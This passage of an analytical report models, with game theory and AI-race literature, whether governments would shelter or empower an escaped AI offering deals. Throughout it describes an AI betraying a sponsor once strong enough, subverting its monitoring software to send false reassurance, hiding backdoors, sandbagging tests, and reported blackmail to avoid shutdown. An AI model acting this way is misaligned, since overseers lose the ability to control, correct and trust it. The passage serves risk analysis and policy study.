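Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's future. The ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned that it would bring the United States into the war, and the commanders privately expected the same. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, the Admiralty asked him what position he thought Germany would be in by autumn if it didn't use its submarines. The emperor and his advisers approved the campaign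 on 9 January, and President Wilson asked Congress to declare war in April.

The Admiralty's answer gave no estimate of the campaign's chances and relied entirely on how bad the alternative looked. An AI's supporters in a desperate government would use the same sort of argument. Britain's leaders, by contrast, expected to win eventually and were willing to extend the vote to reward working people for their sacrifices, so they could stay in office without a gamble.

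The evidence that leaders gamble in this way is suggestive but thin. Downs and Rocke's paper is a formal analysis, and Goemans and Fey admit that their single case can't replace a test across many cases. They chose it because it arguably changed history, so it can't show how common such gambles are. German leaders also faced smaller stakes. They risked defeat, revolution and perhaps their own lives, but they did not think they were risking the death of everyone in Germany.

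### The ruler's survival and the country's

The gap between a ruler's interests and his country's could be widest for a dictator who expects to be killed if he falls from power. Being overthrown after a defeat may be no better for him than being destroyed by an AI, since he dies either way. In the model, his own L is then as large as his own D. With r still at 0.2, the chance of betrayal he would tolerate rises from 2 per cent to 21 per cent, although the country's interests have not changed.

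A president who expects a safe retirement after losing an election has much less reason to gamble. Goemans and Fey suggest that democratic leaders have better prospects after losing office than authoritarian ones, but they leave the consequences to future research. They also guess that leaders who must satisfy a larger group of people would take bigger risks when losing and smaller ones when winning. Dictatorships may not always be more likely to accept such a deal, because even a dictator needs generals and engineers to carry it out, and many of them could expect to survive his fall.

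An AI could also try to make a secure leader desperate, for example with the bioweapon threats Shulman imagined, though this would be coercion rather than an offer of advantage. Patel thought a government would rather see most of its population die than lose all power to an AI. Shulman replied that leaders might be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that could turn out to be true. That choice resembles the one in the $3,000 experiment, with refusal as the certain loss.

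### Would an informed government refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone built a superintelligence (an AI far cleverer than people) with current methods, it would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that a government that understood this would have no incentive to race ahead and would want a treaty, because its leaders don't want to die. The page is about states that build superintelligence themselves, but the same reasoning should apply to a state that shelters one.

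If p is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the objection succeeds. Under the model, a government facing a 95 per cent chance of betrayal should accept only if it thinks domination by its rival is both almost certain and about as bad as extinction. Concern for relative gains would rarely be strong enough to justify accepting, and even the doomed dictator should refuse unless he is at least 95 per cent sure of being overthrown.

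But the objection depends on leaders believing that p is high. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the model, this could be a reasonable choice by the government's own standards. If L is 200, the government should take those odds once it sees slightly more than a one in five chance that its rival will otherwise dominate it.

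Leaders who wanted an authoritative estimate of p would find that experts disagree. Shulman illustrated this in 2023 with the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risk of catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause and seemed somewhat less worried than Hinton. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger as something engineers would easily deal with later.

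These are the views of only three people, and they are about AI in general. But Shulman pointed out that an official who cares only about outpacing rivals could promote LeCun's view and continue at full speed. He hoped that research would bring more agreement before governments had to choose. Without that agreement, a government could read all the experts and still accept the offer.

A fugitive AI has already defied the people who made it, which should raise officials' estimate of the danger. Even an official who agrees with LeCun about AI in general has a specific reason to distrust it. A government's own system has no such record and may look safe after years of useful work. The objection is therefore stronger against sheltering a fugitive AI than against empowering the government's own system.

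An official could also agree with everything in the book and still think the offer was safe, because the AI making it might fall well short of superintelligence. He might plan to use the AI for a year and switch it off before it became dangerous.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

If Anyone Builds It also cites the history of nuclear weapons. North Korea broke international law to build them, but it has not used them against its enemies, because nobody wins a nuclear holocaust. There has been no large-scale nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the first atomic bomb, although many experts after the Second World War predicted one.

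This is evidence that leaders will forgo an attack they are confident would destroy them. But accepting an AI's offer is more like acquiring nuclear weapons than firing them, and North Korea did acquire them. So did several other states, which accepted some chance of nuclear war in exchange for security. By that comparison, nuclear history partly supports the idea that a state would take the deal.

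The dangers are also easier to see in the nuclear case. Everyone agrees about what a nuclear bomb does, and a leader who attacks another nuclear power can expect retaliation within hours. An AI might betray its host years after the deal, having first delivered real benefits. Because a warhead has no aims of its own, leaders can mostly prevent a nuclear war by refraining from using their weapons, whereas a government that had accepted the AI's offer would also depend on the AI's restraint.

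Eighty years without a large nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one throughout.

### Leaders who do not know what they are accepting

A government might not realise that it is dealing with an AI, or might mistake the AI for an ordinary tool. Its estimate of p would then be close to zero, and accepting would look sensible whenever the deal offered any benefit, even if the government had no frightening rival or desperate ruler.

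Patel's suggestion that an AI could pose as a criminal gang is one version of this, and it seems most plausible for small favours. An intelligence agency might well trade some server space for stolen passwords without finding out who was supplying them. It would ask more questions if the gang wanted a power station and a robot factory, or if an unknown and highly capable supplier appeared shortly after another country announced that an AI had escaped.

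The more serious possibility is that the government mistakes the AI for an obedient tool, because the AI wouldn't have to hide what it was. In Shulman's scenario, AIs have secretly subverted their own servers and also control the software meant to monitor them. Officials therefore keep receiving reassuring reports, and countries worried about their rivals keep expanding what the AIs are allowed to do.

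Patel compared this with a trick that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described when he received the Turing Award. Thompson explained how a programmer could hide a backdoor in a computer system so that nobody would find it by reading the system's source code. If one person could do that, a very capable AI that writes much of a government's software might do it too.

Shulman's scenario makes the strong assumption that the AIs have subverted every check on them, including checks by other AIs. Officials might learn the truth in time if even one independent check still worked. Otherwise, the argument about informed governments would not help, because officials approving the budget for another data centre would not think they were making a deal with anyone.

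## How does distrust between rivals make refusal harder?

Refusal isn't safe if another state might accept, although it was safe in the last section's model. A government therefore has to guess what its rivals will do.

### Adding a rival

Let s be the chance that a rival accepts if this government refuses, and suppose that a betrayal would harm both countries equally, whichever one hosted the AI. Accepting is still worth (1 − p)G − pD on average, where G is the gain from an honest deal, D the loss from betrayal and p the chance of it. Refusing is now worth −rL − psD. As before, rL is the danger of domination by the rival. The new term, psD, is the danger that the rival accepts and the AI betrays everyone. Accepting is better when:

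(1 − p)G + rL > p(1 − s)D

A government that refuses gives up everything the AI was offering, but it removes the whole danger of betrayal only if its rival is certain to refuse too. If the rival would accept half the time, refusing removes only half the danger.

Suppose G is 10, L is 50, D is 1,000 and r is 0.2, as before, and the chance of betrayal is 10 per cent. For a government that trusts its rival completely, the left side is 19 and the right side is 100, so it should refuse. If its trust falls, it should still refuse until s passes about 0.81. Beyond that point it should accept, even though the AI is as dangerous as before.

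The government would tolerate at most a 2 per cent chance of betrayal when s is zero, 4 per cent when s is 0.5, and 18 per cent when s is 0.9. Even a government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, and put the chance of betrayal at 95 per cent, would accept if it was about 99 per cent sure that its rival would. A government that is well informed about the AI will therefore refuse only if it also believes that other governments are well informed.

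### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

Now suppose that two governments in the same position receive the offer at the same time, and each decides without knowing what the other has chosen. With p at 0.1, each does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual refusal and mutual acceptance are both stable. Both governments prefer mutual refusal, but to refuse, each needs to be fairly confident that the other will refuse too.

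If p is below about 2 per cent, each government would accept even if it were certain the other would refuse. In the simple model both governments would be pleased with the result, so this isn't yet a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one when the benefit is an advantage over the other side, since they can't both have that.

The table below has two changes to reflect this. If both accept, their gains cancel out and r stays at 0.2. If only one accepts, the chance that it dominates the other rises to 0.6. The figures are this government's average outcomes.

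| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | −10 | −10 |
| Only this government accepts | −91 | −0.1 |
| Only the rival accepts | −130 | −40 |
| Both accept | −110 | −20 |

When p is 0.01, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting no matter what the rival does, so both accept and get −20, when they could have had −10 if both had refused. When p is 0.1, it is still an assurance game, because each government should do whatever it expects the rival to do. This makes a more dangerous AI easier to resist together. Governments that are frightened enough need only reassure each other that they will refuse, but if they are only slightly frightened, they would break a promise to refuse even if each trusted the other to keep it.

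The first formula also kept r fixed, which made refusal look too easy. If the rival's acceptance raised r from 0.2 to 0.6 in that formula too, the government would accept once s passed about 0.68 instead of 0.81.

The table also makes refusal look too hard by assuming that an AI with two hosts is no more likely to betray them than an AI with one. A second host would probably add danger, because it would give the AI more compute, another protected site and another set of officials who might make a mistake. If p is 10 per cent with one host and more than 12 per cent with two, then on the table's other assumptions a government should refuse even when it is certain that its rival has accepted.

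"They will do it anyway" is therefore a good reason to accept only if joining in adds very little risk. That might be true for a small country following the United States or China, since its few chips would hardly change what the AI could do. It would be much harder to argue if either great power were following the other.

### Separate offers

An AI that wanted a host could try to raise each government's estimate of s. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) explains how a monopolist can use a similar tactic to get customers to sign contracts that hurt them all.

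Suppose a new supplier would save each of three customers £10, but needs two of them to cover its costs. The existing seller offers each customer £1 to promise never to buy from anyone else. A customer who expects the other two to sign thinks the new supplier will never open, so they lose nothing by signing and gain £1. All three sign, and each ends up £9 worse off than if all had refused. If the customers trust one another enough to refuse, the seller can divide and conquer by paying two of them slightly more than £10 each and offering nothing to the third, who has no alternative once the others have signed. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analysed a wider class of deals in which each contract affects people who haven't signed it, so one party can gain by making refusal less attractive.

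The gain the AI must offer changes in the same way in the two-state model. With p at 0.1, the AI must offer a gain of 100 to a government that is sure its rival will refuse, but only about 44 if s is 0.5 and 11 if s is 0.8. Once s passes 0.9, it needn't offer any gain beyond protection from the rival. The AI could therefore win over one government with a large offer, let the rival find out, and then recruit the rival with a much smaller one.

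Applying this to AI is an inference, because neither paper is about AI or about states that might be destroyed. The situations also differ in important ways. A seller pays cash under contracts that courts enforce, while an AI would mostly be offering promises. Governments can also call each other and compare offers, and officials might notice that an AI can't give each side an advantage over the other.

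But the AI might not have to lie, because a government that receives a secret offer will worry that its rival has received one too, whether or not the AI mentions it.

### Models of AI races

Most formal work on this kind of rivalry is about how fast teams or countries develop AI, and none of the models below includes an AI that makes offers. The models fit empowering better than sheltering, because empowering, like racing to develop AI, means giving up some safety to get ahead.

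*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

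More enmity always makes disaster more likely in this model, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information about capability can too. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and capability can be anything from 0 to 2. According to the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

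An AI could exploit this by telling a government, perhaps truthfully, exactly how close its rival was. But the result concerns teams that learn about capability and have no agreement to check, so it isn't a reason for rivals to hide everything from each other. In an assurance game, a government wants to know whether its rival has refused, and that information makes refusal easier.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that rivals are doomed to race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing extremely dangerous. A country about to lose the race might attack, a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overpower their own democracy.

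They illustrate the temptation with an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. This resembles the case in the last section where domination was as bad as destruction.

But Katzke and Futerman argue that neither country would want to build if each could be sure that the other would hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is an assurance game, so a believable promise to hold back if the other side does could be enough to prevent a race. These payoffs reflect their conclusion more than they prove it, because a country that expected more than 10 from racing alone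 would still break its promise.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates when a side would be tempted to build AI if its rival doesn't. If neither side builds, neither gains or loses anything. If one side builds alone, it gains W unless it loses control, in which case everyone loses D. Building alone is tempting only if the chance of losing control is below W / (W + D), which is 10 per cent if D is nine times W. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

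That last point assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. In the report's two-state model, a rival might become dominant through ordinary means even if both governments refuse the AI, so L still matters. The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a comment below the essay, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could cause one too, holding back might be best whatever the other side did. The danger from a second host has the same effect.

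*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first. Accelerating against a rival that develops normally therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

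For example, if winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40 and x is 0.3, both countries accelerate if they estimate the shared cost at less than 12. Above 12, mutual caution is also stable. In a version with many rounds, countries can punish each other for accelerating, which helps sustain caution if they value steady progress and can detect cheating. In the model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, which is rarely true of real rivals.

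*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries, one of which may be ahead. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and compares the harm of catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once the harm is about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. But a country will pause while its rival races only if the harm is nearly 9 times that value. Between those figures, a country will pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

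The formulas give a different result when one country is well ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both behave alike. If a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. An AI's offer would be most attractive to a lagging power in this situation. Reassurance from the leader wouldn't help, because the laggard is racing on the belief that the leader has already stopped.

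Roussel and colleagues are optimistic overall, arguing that fear of losing control has been growing and that a pause may be closer to each state's self-interest than people think. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Much of their case rests on open letters, opinion polls and safety summits, which are weak evidence of how a government would act when offered an advantage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

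In all of these models, restraint can be rational without altruism, and it becomes easier as the shared danger grows. The models can't show how dangerous governments believe AI to be, or how much those governments trust each other.

### Guessing what the rival has done

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a matching response. Abraham and colleagues, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that this happens especially when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. If an American agency lifted restraints on a model so it could defend power stations against hackers, Chinese officials would see a system that could now attack power stations too.

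Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can reach very different conclusions about which is ahead. Even an unjustified fear that AI had made a disarming strike possible could make them quick to act in a crisis.

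Governments would also struggle to tell whether a rival had accepted an AI's offer. Katzke and Futerman think a country couldn't hide a project to build superintelligence, because it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. But sheltering an AI that already exists might require only space in an existing data centre, at least at first. Empowering an AI would be even harder to detect, since officials could do it by changing a system's permissions.

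In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that monitoring is difficult because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects would be stable only if the countries could see into each other's projects. That is probably possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it might not stay possible.

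Secrecy would also hurt a government that had refused the offer, because it would have trouble proving that it had. Its rival might then accept out of fear, leaving both with the outcome neither wanted. Verification could help, but governments would have to set it up before they needed it.

### Warnings from a rival

The country that lost control of an AI would usually know the most about how dangerous it was. If the AI had escaped from an American company, the United States would have its test results and the records of its behaviour, and would presumably warn China not to shelter it. But the United States would also want China to refuse a safe AI that could help China catch up, so Chinese officials would expect the same warning whether or not the AI was dangerous.

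Suppose the leaders of a rival state think there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is dangerous, and are sure that Washington would warn them if it was. If they think Washington would also give a false warning about a safe AI 90 per cent of the time, a warning should raise their estimate only to 53 per cent. If they think it would do so 10 per cent of the time, their estimate should rise to 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a true warning could have almost no effect between countries that distrust each other.

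American companies have given China reasons for suspicion. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Anthropic is also among the companies that warn most often about the dangers of AI. Amodei may well be sincere about both, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic's warnings are meant to make AI safer or to help democracies gain military superiority.

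The United States could try to support its warning with evidence. But detailed evidence might reveal how the company had built and trained the AI, which is partly what China would want from the deal. A warning would be more convincing if the country giving it had made a sacrifice, for instance if American agencies had stopped using every copy of the same system. The AI could also correctly point out that its accusers had an interest in destroying it.

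The same problem applies to empowering an AI. If China warned that the Pentagon was giving its own AI too much freedom, American officials would probably assume that China wanted to slow them down.

### Is there really a race?

All this matters less if the United States and China aren't racing. Rendall and colleagues describe the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, where in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. They say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

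There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to race.

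If Rendall and colleagues are right, American officials may be overestimating how likely China is to accept an AI's offer. In the first example, an official who put s at 0.85 should accept and one who put it at 0.5 should refuse, so this mistake could change the decision. Correcting it might be difficult. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If American leaders wrongly believed that China was racing, the United States could lift restraints, and China might then start racing in response. However, China's present restraint is only weak evidence that it would refuse a finished system built by someone else.

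James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that a country with far better AI could safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker couldn't test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, L is smaller for nuclear states than many people fear, but this would make refusal only slightly easier. In the first example, cutting L from 50 to 10 raises the government's threshold for accepting only from 0.81 to 0.89, because most of the pressure to accept comes from expecting the rival to endanger everyone anyway.

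Karnofsky rejected the idea that everyone in AI would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that many of those involved don't believe in the risks and that some may not care about them. He thought Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, and that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the field.

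Karnofsky was working at Anthropic by then and his wife had co-founded it, so he had a personal interest in the view that taking part in the race is defensible. He was talking mainly about companies, but his point may also apply to governments. Some of the models above leave it out by assuming that both sides see the same danger. A government that thinks p is close to zero will accept the AI's offer whatever its rivals do or promise.

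Distrust would still matter to everyone else. If one powerful government clearly didn't believe the AI was dangerous, its more cautious rivals would have to set s close to 1, and they might then accept an offer they thought was terrible. Reassuring that government would achieve nothing. Somebody would have to convince it of the danger, and the countries trying hardest would probably be its rivals.

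## Could a sponsor state trust the AI or keep control of it?

So far we have treated the chance of betrayal, p, as a fixed property of the AI. But a government that takes the deal changes p, because it gives the AI data centres, electricity and protection, which make the AI less dependent on its sponsor. The AI might be sincere when it makes its promises and still have good reason to break them three years later.

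### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments don't settle without fighting. One of his answers was that governments bluff about their strength. Another was the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one side would later gain by breaking it, and nobody can force that side to comply.

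Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would like it even better if he could shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day helps a shopkeeper and a regular customer cooperate, because either can stop dealing with the other if cheated. It doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is killed can't punish the other by refusing to cooperate later.

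In Fearon's model of a rising power, as with the gunslingers, neither side has misunderstood the other. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but once it is stronger it will ask for more, and its neighbour will have to agree. The neighbour may attack first because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

An AI's offer most resembles a third case, in which the two sides are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise not to do so may have contributed to a war neither side wanted. A data centre similarly puts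 whoever receives it in a better position to demand another.

### A deal in stages

A cautious government would probably offer the AI a little at a time. If it hands over one data centre a year, at a cost of 5, and receives technology worth 15, it gains 10 every year.

The AI values continuing the deal at 40. Seizing control would be worth 100 to it, and a failed attempt would be worth nothing. Its chance of success is 5 per cent at the start and rises by 10 percentage points with each data centre, so an attempt is worth 15 after the first, 25 after the second, 35 after the third and 45 after the fourth. The AI therefore keeps to the deal for three years and breaks it in the fourth. The government has gained 30 from the first three years and now faces a 45 per cent chance of a disaster valued at 1,000 in the earlier model.

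These numbers are invented, but in this example an AI that would always keep its word and one that was waiting for the fourth data centre would behave identically for three years. A good record over that period would therefore be weak evidence that the AI could be trusted.

The government could plan to stop at three data centres, but the AI valued the deal at 40 on the basis that it would keep growing. If the AI learns that no more data centres are coming, it may value the deal at only 30, and it would then do better to break its word after the third. The government also has to know the AI's chance of success fairly accurately. If the true figure is 10 points higher than officials believe, the danger begins at the third data centre.

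The government could instead offer the AI more as it grew stronger. After the fourth data centre, a deal worth 50 would be enough to keep the AI loyal. But if the AI wants compute, giving it compute makes it stronger again, and the government has to raise its offer the following year. The government might end up taking orders from the AI without the AI breaking a promise, much as declining states fear in Fearon's account.

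The AI has reason to distrust the government too. Once it had delivered its best secrets, the government could delete it or sell it back to the country it fled. The government would do best to break the agreement early, while it can still easily overpower the AI, whereas the AI would do best to wait. An AI that understood this would ask at the outset for control of the buildings that house it, and a sensible government should be more reluctant to grant that than any other concession.

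### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. If each side had an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, each could expect to get 40 per cent of the total by fighting. Both would do better with any split that gave each more than that. But Goldstein argues that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to agree on such a split.

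They would probably disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and no war of this kind has ever been fought. AIs would also be getting stronger, possibly in jumps. Goldstein considers sudden shifts in power among the most dangerous, citing later work in which Fearon argued that rational opponents may be able to manage a gradual shift. Many of the customs that limit human wars would also be missing, because an AI may have no cities or civilians that its enemy could agree to spare.

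The point about jumps matters most to a sponsor, because small stages are useful only if each one changes the balance of power slightly. The abrupt jump at Zero Energy between one model and the next suggests that abilities don't always grow gradually.

Goldstein also points out that some of the terms a government would care about most would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. An off switch is also hard to divide. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems. That applies here, because the AI might accept an off switch if it could be sure when the government would use it.

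His proposed remedies include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and perhaps giving AIs their own territory, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He suggests Antarctica. Such a territory would be close to the headquarters Karnofsky was worried about. A cap would make a sponsor safer, but it would remove much of the reason for the deal, because ordinary models would soon overtake an AI that couldn't improve.

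### Would legal rights make the deal stable?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a similar conflict and proposes a legal solution. In its model, humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

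"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. It also argues that a simple promise not to switch AIs off would be unreliable, because keeping it would cost people more as AI labour became more valuable. The paper instead proposes giving AIs the right to own property, to sue and to make ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size.

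If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades earn each side slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Peace then becomes stable if each side expects the other to keep it, although mutual attack remains stable too. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, because those rights could quickly upset the balance.

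This seems to contradict Fearon's gunslingers, who gain nothing from meeting every day. The conclusions differ because the gunslingers would rather kill than coexist however long the peace lasts, while Salib and Goldstein assume that a long enough peace is worth more than victory. They accept that an AI would stop trading if it could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour. They think that point may be far off, since even an AI that was better than people at everything might prefer that people maintain its servers while it did something more valuable.

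The result also depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 3 and there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each one that the relationship will end, all the future trades together are worth only 3,000, however long the two sides intend to continue. That chance has to be below 0.06 per cent for peace to beat a successful attack. Bigger trades would raise this limit, but a fugitive AI whose enemies were trying to destroy it, in a country whose leader might lose power, would have unusually little reason to count on the distant future.

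Salib and Goldstein's model treats humanity as one player, which is the most important objection to it for a sponsor state. They mention that an AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in return for resources or some freedom. But they expect governments to side with the owner if an AI resists being shut down, and in the sheltering case a government sides with the AI. With two governments, an AI can leave one and bargain with the other, and it needs only one of them to want its help in a fight.

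A sponsor state would be a party to the contract and would also control the court that enforced it. Salib and Goldstein say their model mainly covers decisions below the level of the state, where ordinary law has force. If a company in Pyongyang cheated an AI, a North Korean judge could in theory order the company to pay, but nobody could order the North Korean government to. Their proposal might do more good in the country where the AI started, because an AI that could legally earn computing time at home would have less reason to leave.

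### Why bargain with something you can copy?

A government that holds an AI's weights may not need to make a deal with the AI, because it has more control over it than it would over a human defector. It can copy the model, study it, retrain it to be more obedient and delete any copy that refuses to work. It can also give the same task to a hundred copies and compare their answers, and none of them would remember earlier attempts.

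An AI that foresaw this would try to keep the government from getting its weights. It might stay on rented servers abroad and sell its services over the internet. But the argument that an AI would seek a state's shelter assumes it needs somewhere safer than rented servers. Once it moves into a government's data centre, the government has its weights, unless the AI controls the building. Any capable state would be tempted to agree to the bargain and secretly copy the weights.

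The AI's main remaining bargaining power is its ability to withhold effort. A government can force a model to run, but it can't easily tell whether the model is trying. For a task like breaking into a network, officials may know from published tests what the model can do, and they would notice if it did worse. They would have no such benchmark for a new theory of materials. Coercion therefore works better for small, checkable services than for the large benefits that made the offer tempting. Retraining has the same problem, because engineers can reward only the effort they can measure.

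Recent evidence supports both sides. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, so it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

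Pistillo and colleagues list other behaviours that researchers have seen models show in tests, including sabotage, trying to copy their own weights elsewhere, trying to disable oversight, and lying about what they can do. The last is the closest to withholding effort. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't show that a model will act the same way in use, but add that odd behaviour has occasionally occurred outside the laboratory.

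There is also evidence that retraining can work. According to Graves, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero. Anthropic also found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour improved its conduct far more than showing it examples, which did little. This is encouraging for a government with excellent engineers, but one that only punished disobedience might achieve much less.

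A low score may also mean that the model has recognised the test. Graves describes a tool from Anthropic that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its output suggested that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both suspected a test more often than they said in their written answers. In one case Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the tool showed it considering how to avoid detection. This is a reason to distrust the model, but also some evidence that a developer can detect what a model is hiding.

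None of this research involves an escaped AI negotiating with a government, and Graves is reporting Anthropic's results second-hand. But the success with retraining gives China another reason to study a stolen model instead of bargaining with it. A state without skilled engineers would have more reason to bargain but would be less able to notice when the bargain was going wrong. Copying and retraining are routine when a government empowers its own AI, which may make officials feel safe.

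### Safeguards

The official described earlier, who planned to use the AI for a year and then switch it off, would probably rely on some combination of four precautions.

*Staged exchange* limits how much the government can lose at once. But after each stage, officials would have to judge how strong the AI has become, largely by testing it. If the AI deliberately did badly in the tests, they would underestimate its strength and go on to the next stage.

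*Isolation* means running the AI on machines with no outside connection. It works best when the government asks very little of the AI. An isolated AI can't hack a rival's ministry, so the government would have to connect it to get its most immediate benefit. The government could move the AI's designs and software out on a disk, but then the country's factories and armed forces would be running code that the AI wrote, and somebody would have to find anything it may have hidden there. Isolation is also hard to achieve, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when agents in one of its evaluations attacked the company Hugging Face.

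*Inspection* by the government's own experts avoids relying on the AI's word, if the experts can understand what they are reading. Graves compares the problem with human spies. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while spying for Moscow, and the FBI caught him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames, the Soviet spy in the CIA, passed his polygraph tests. Both men knew how their employers looked for traitors. Graves concludes that monitoring works only to the extent that the person being monitored can't put on an act for it.

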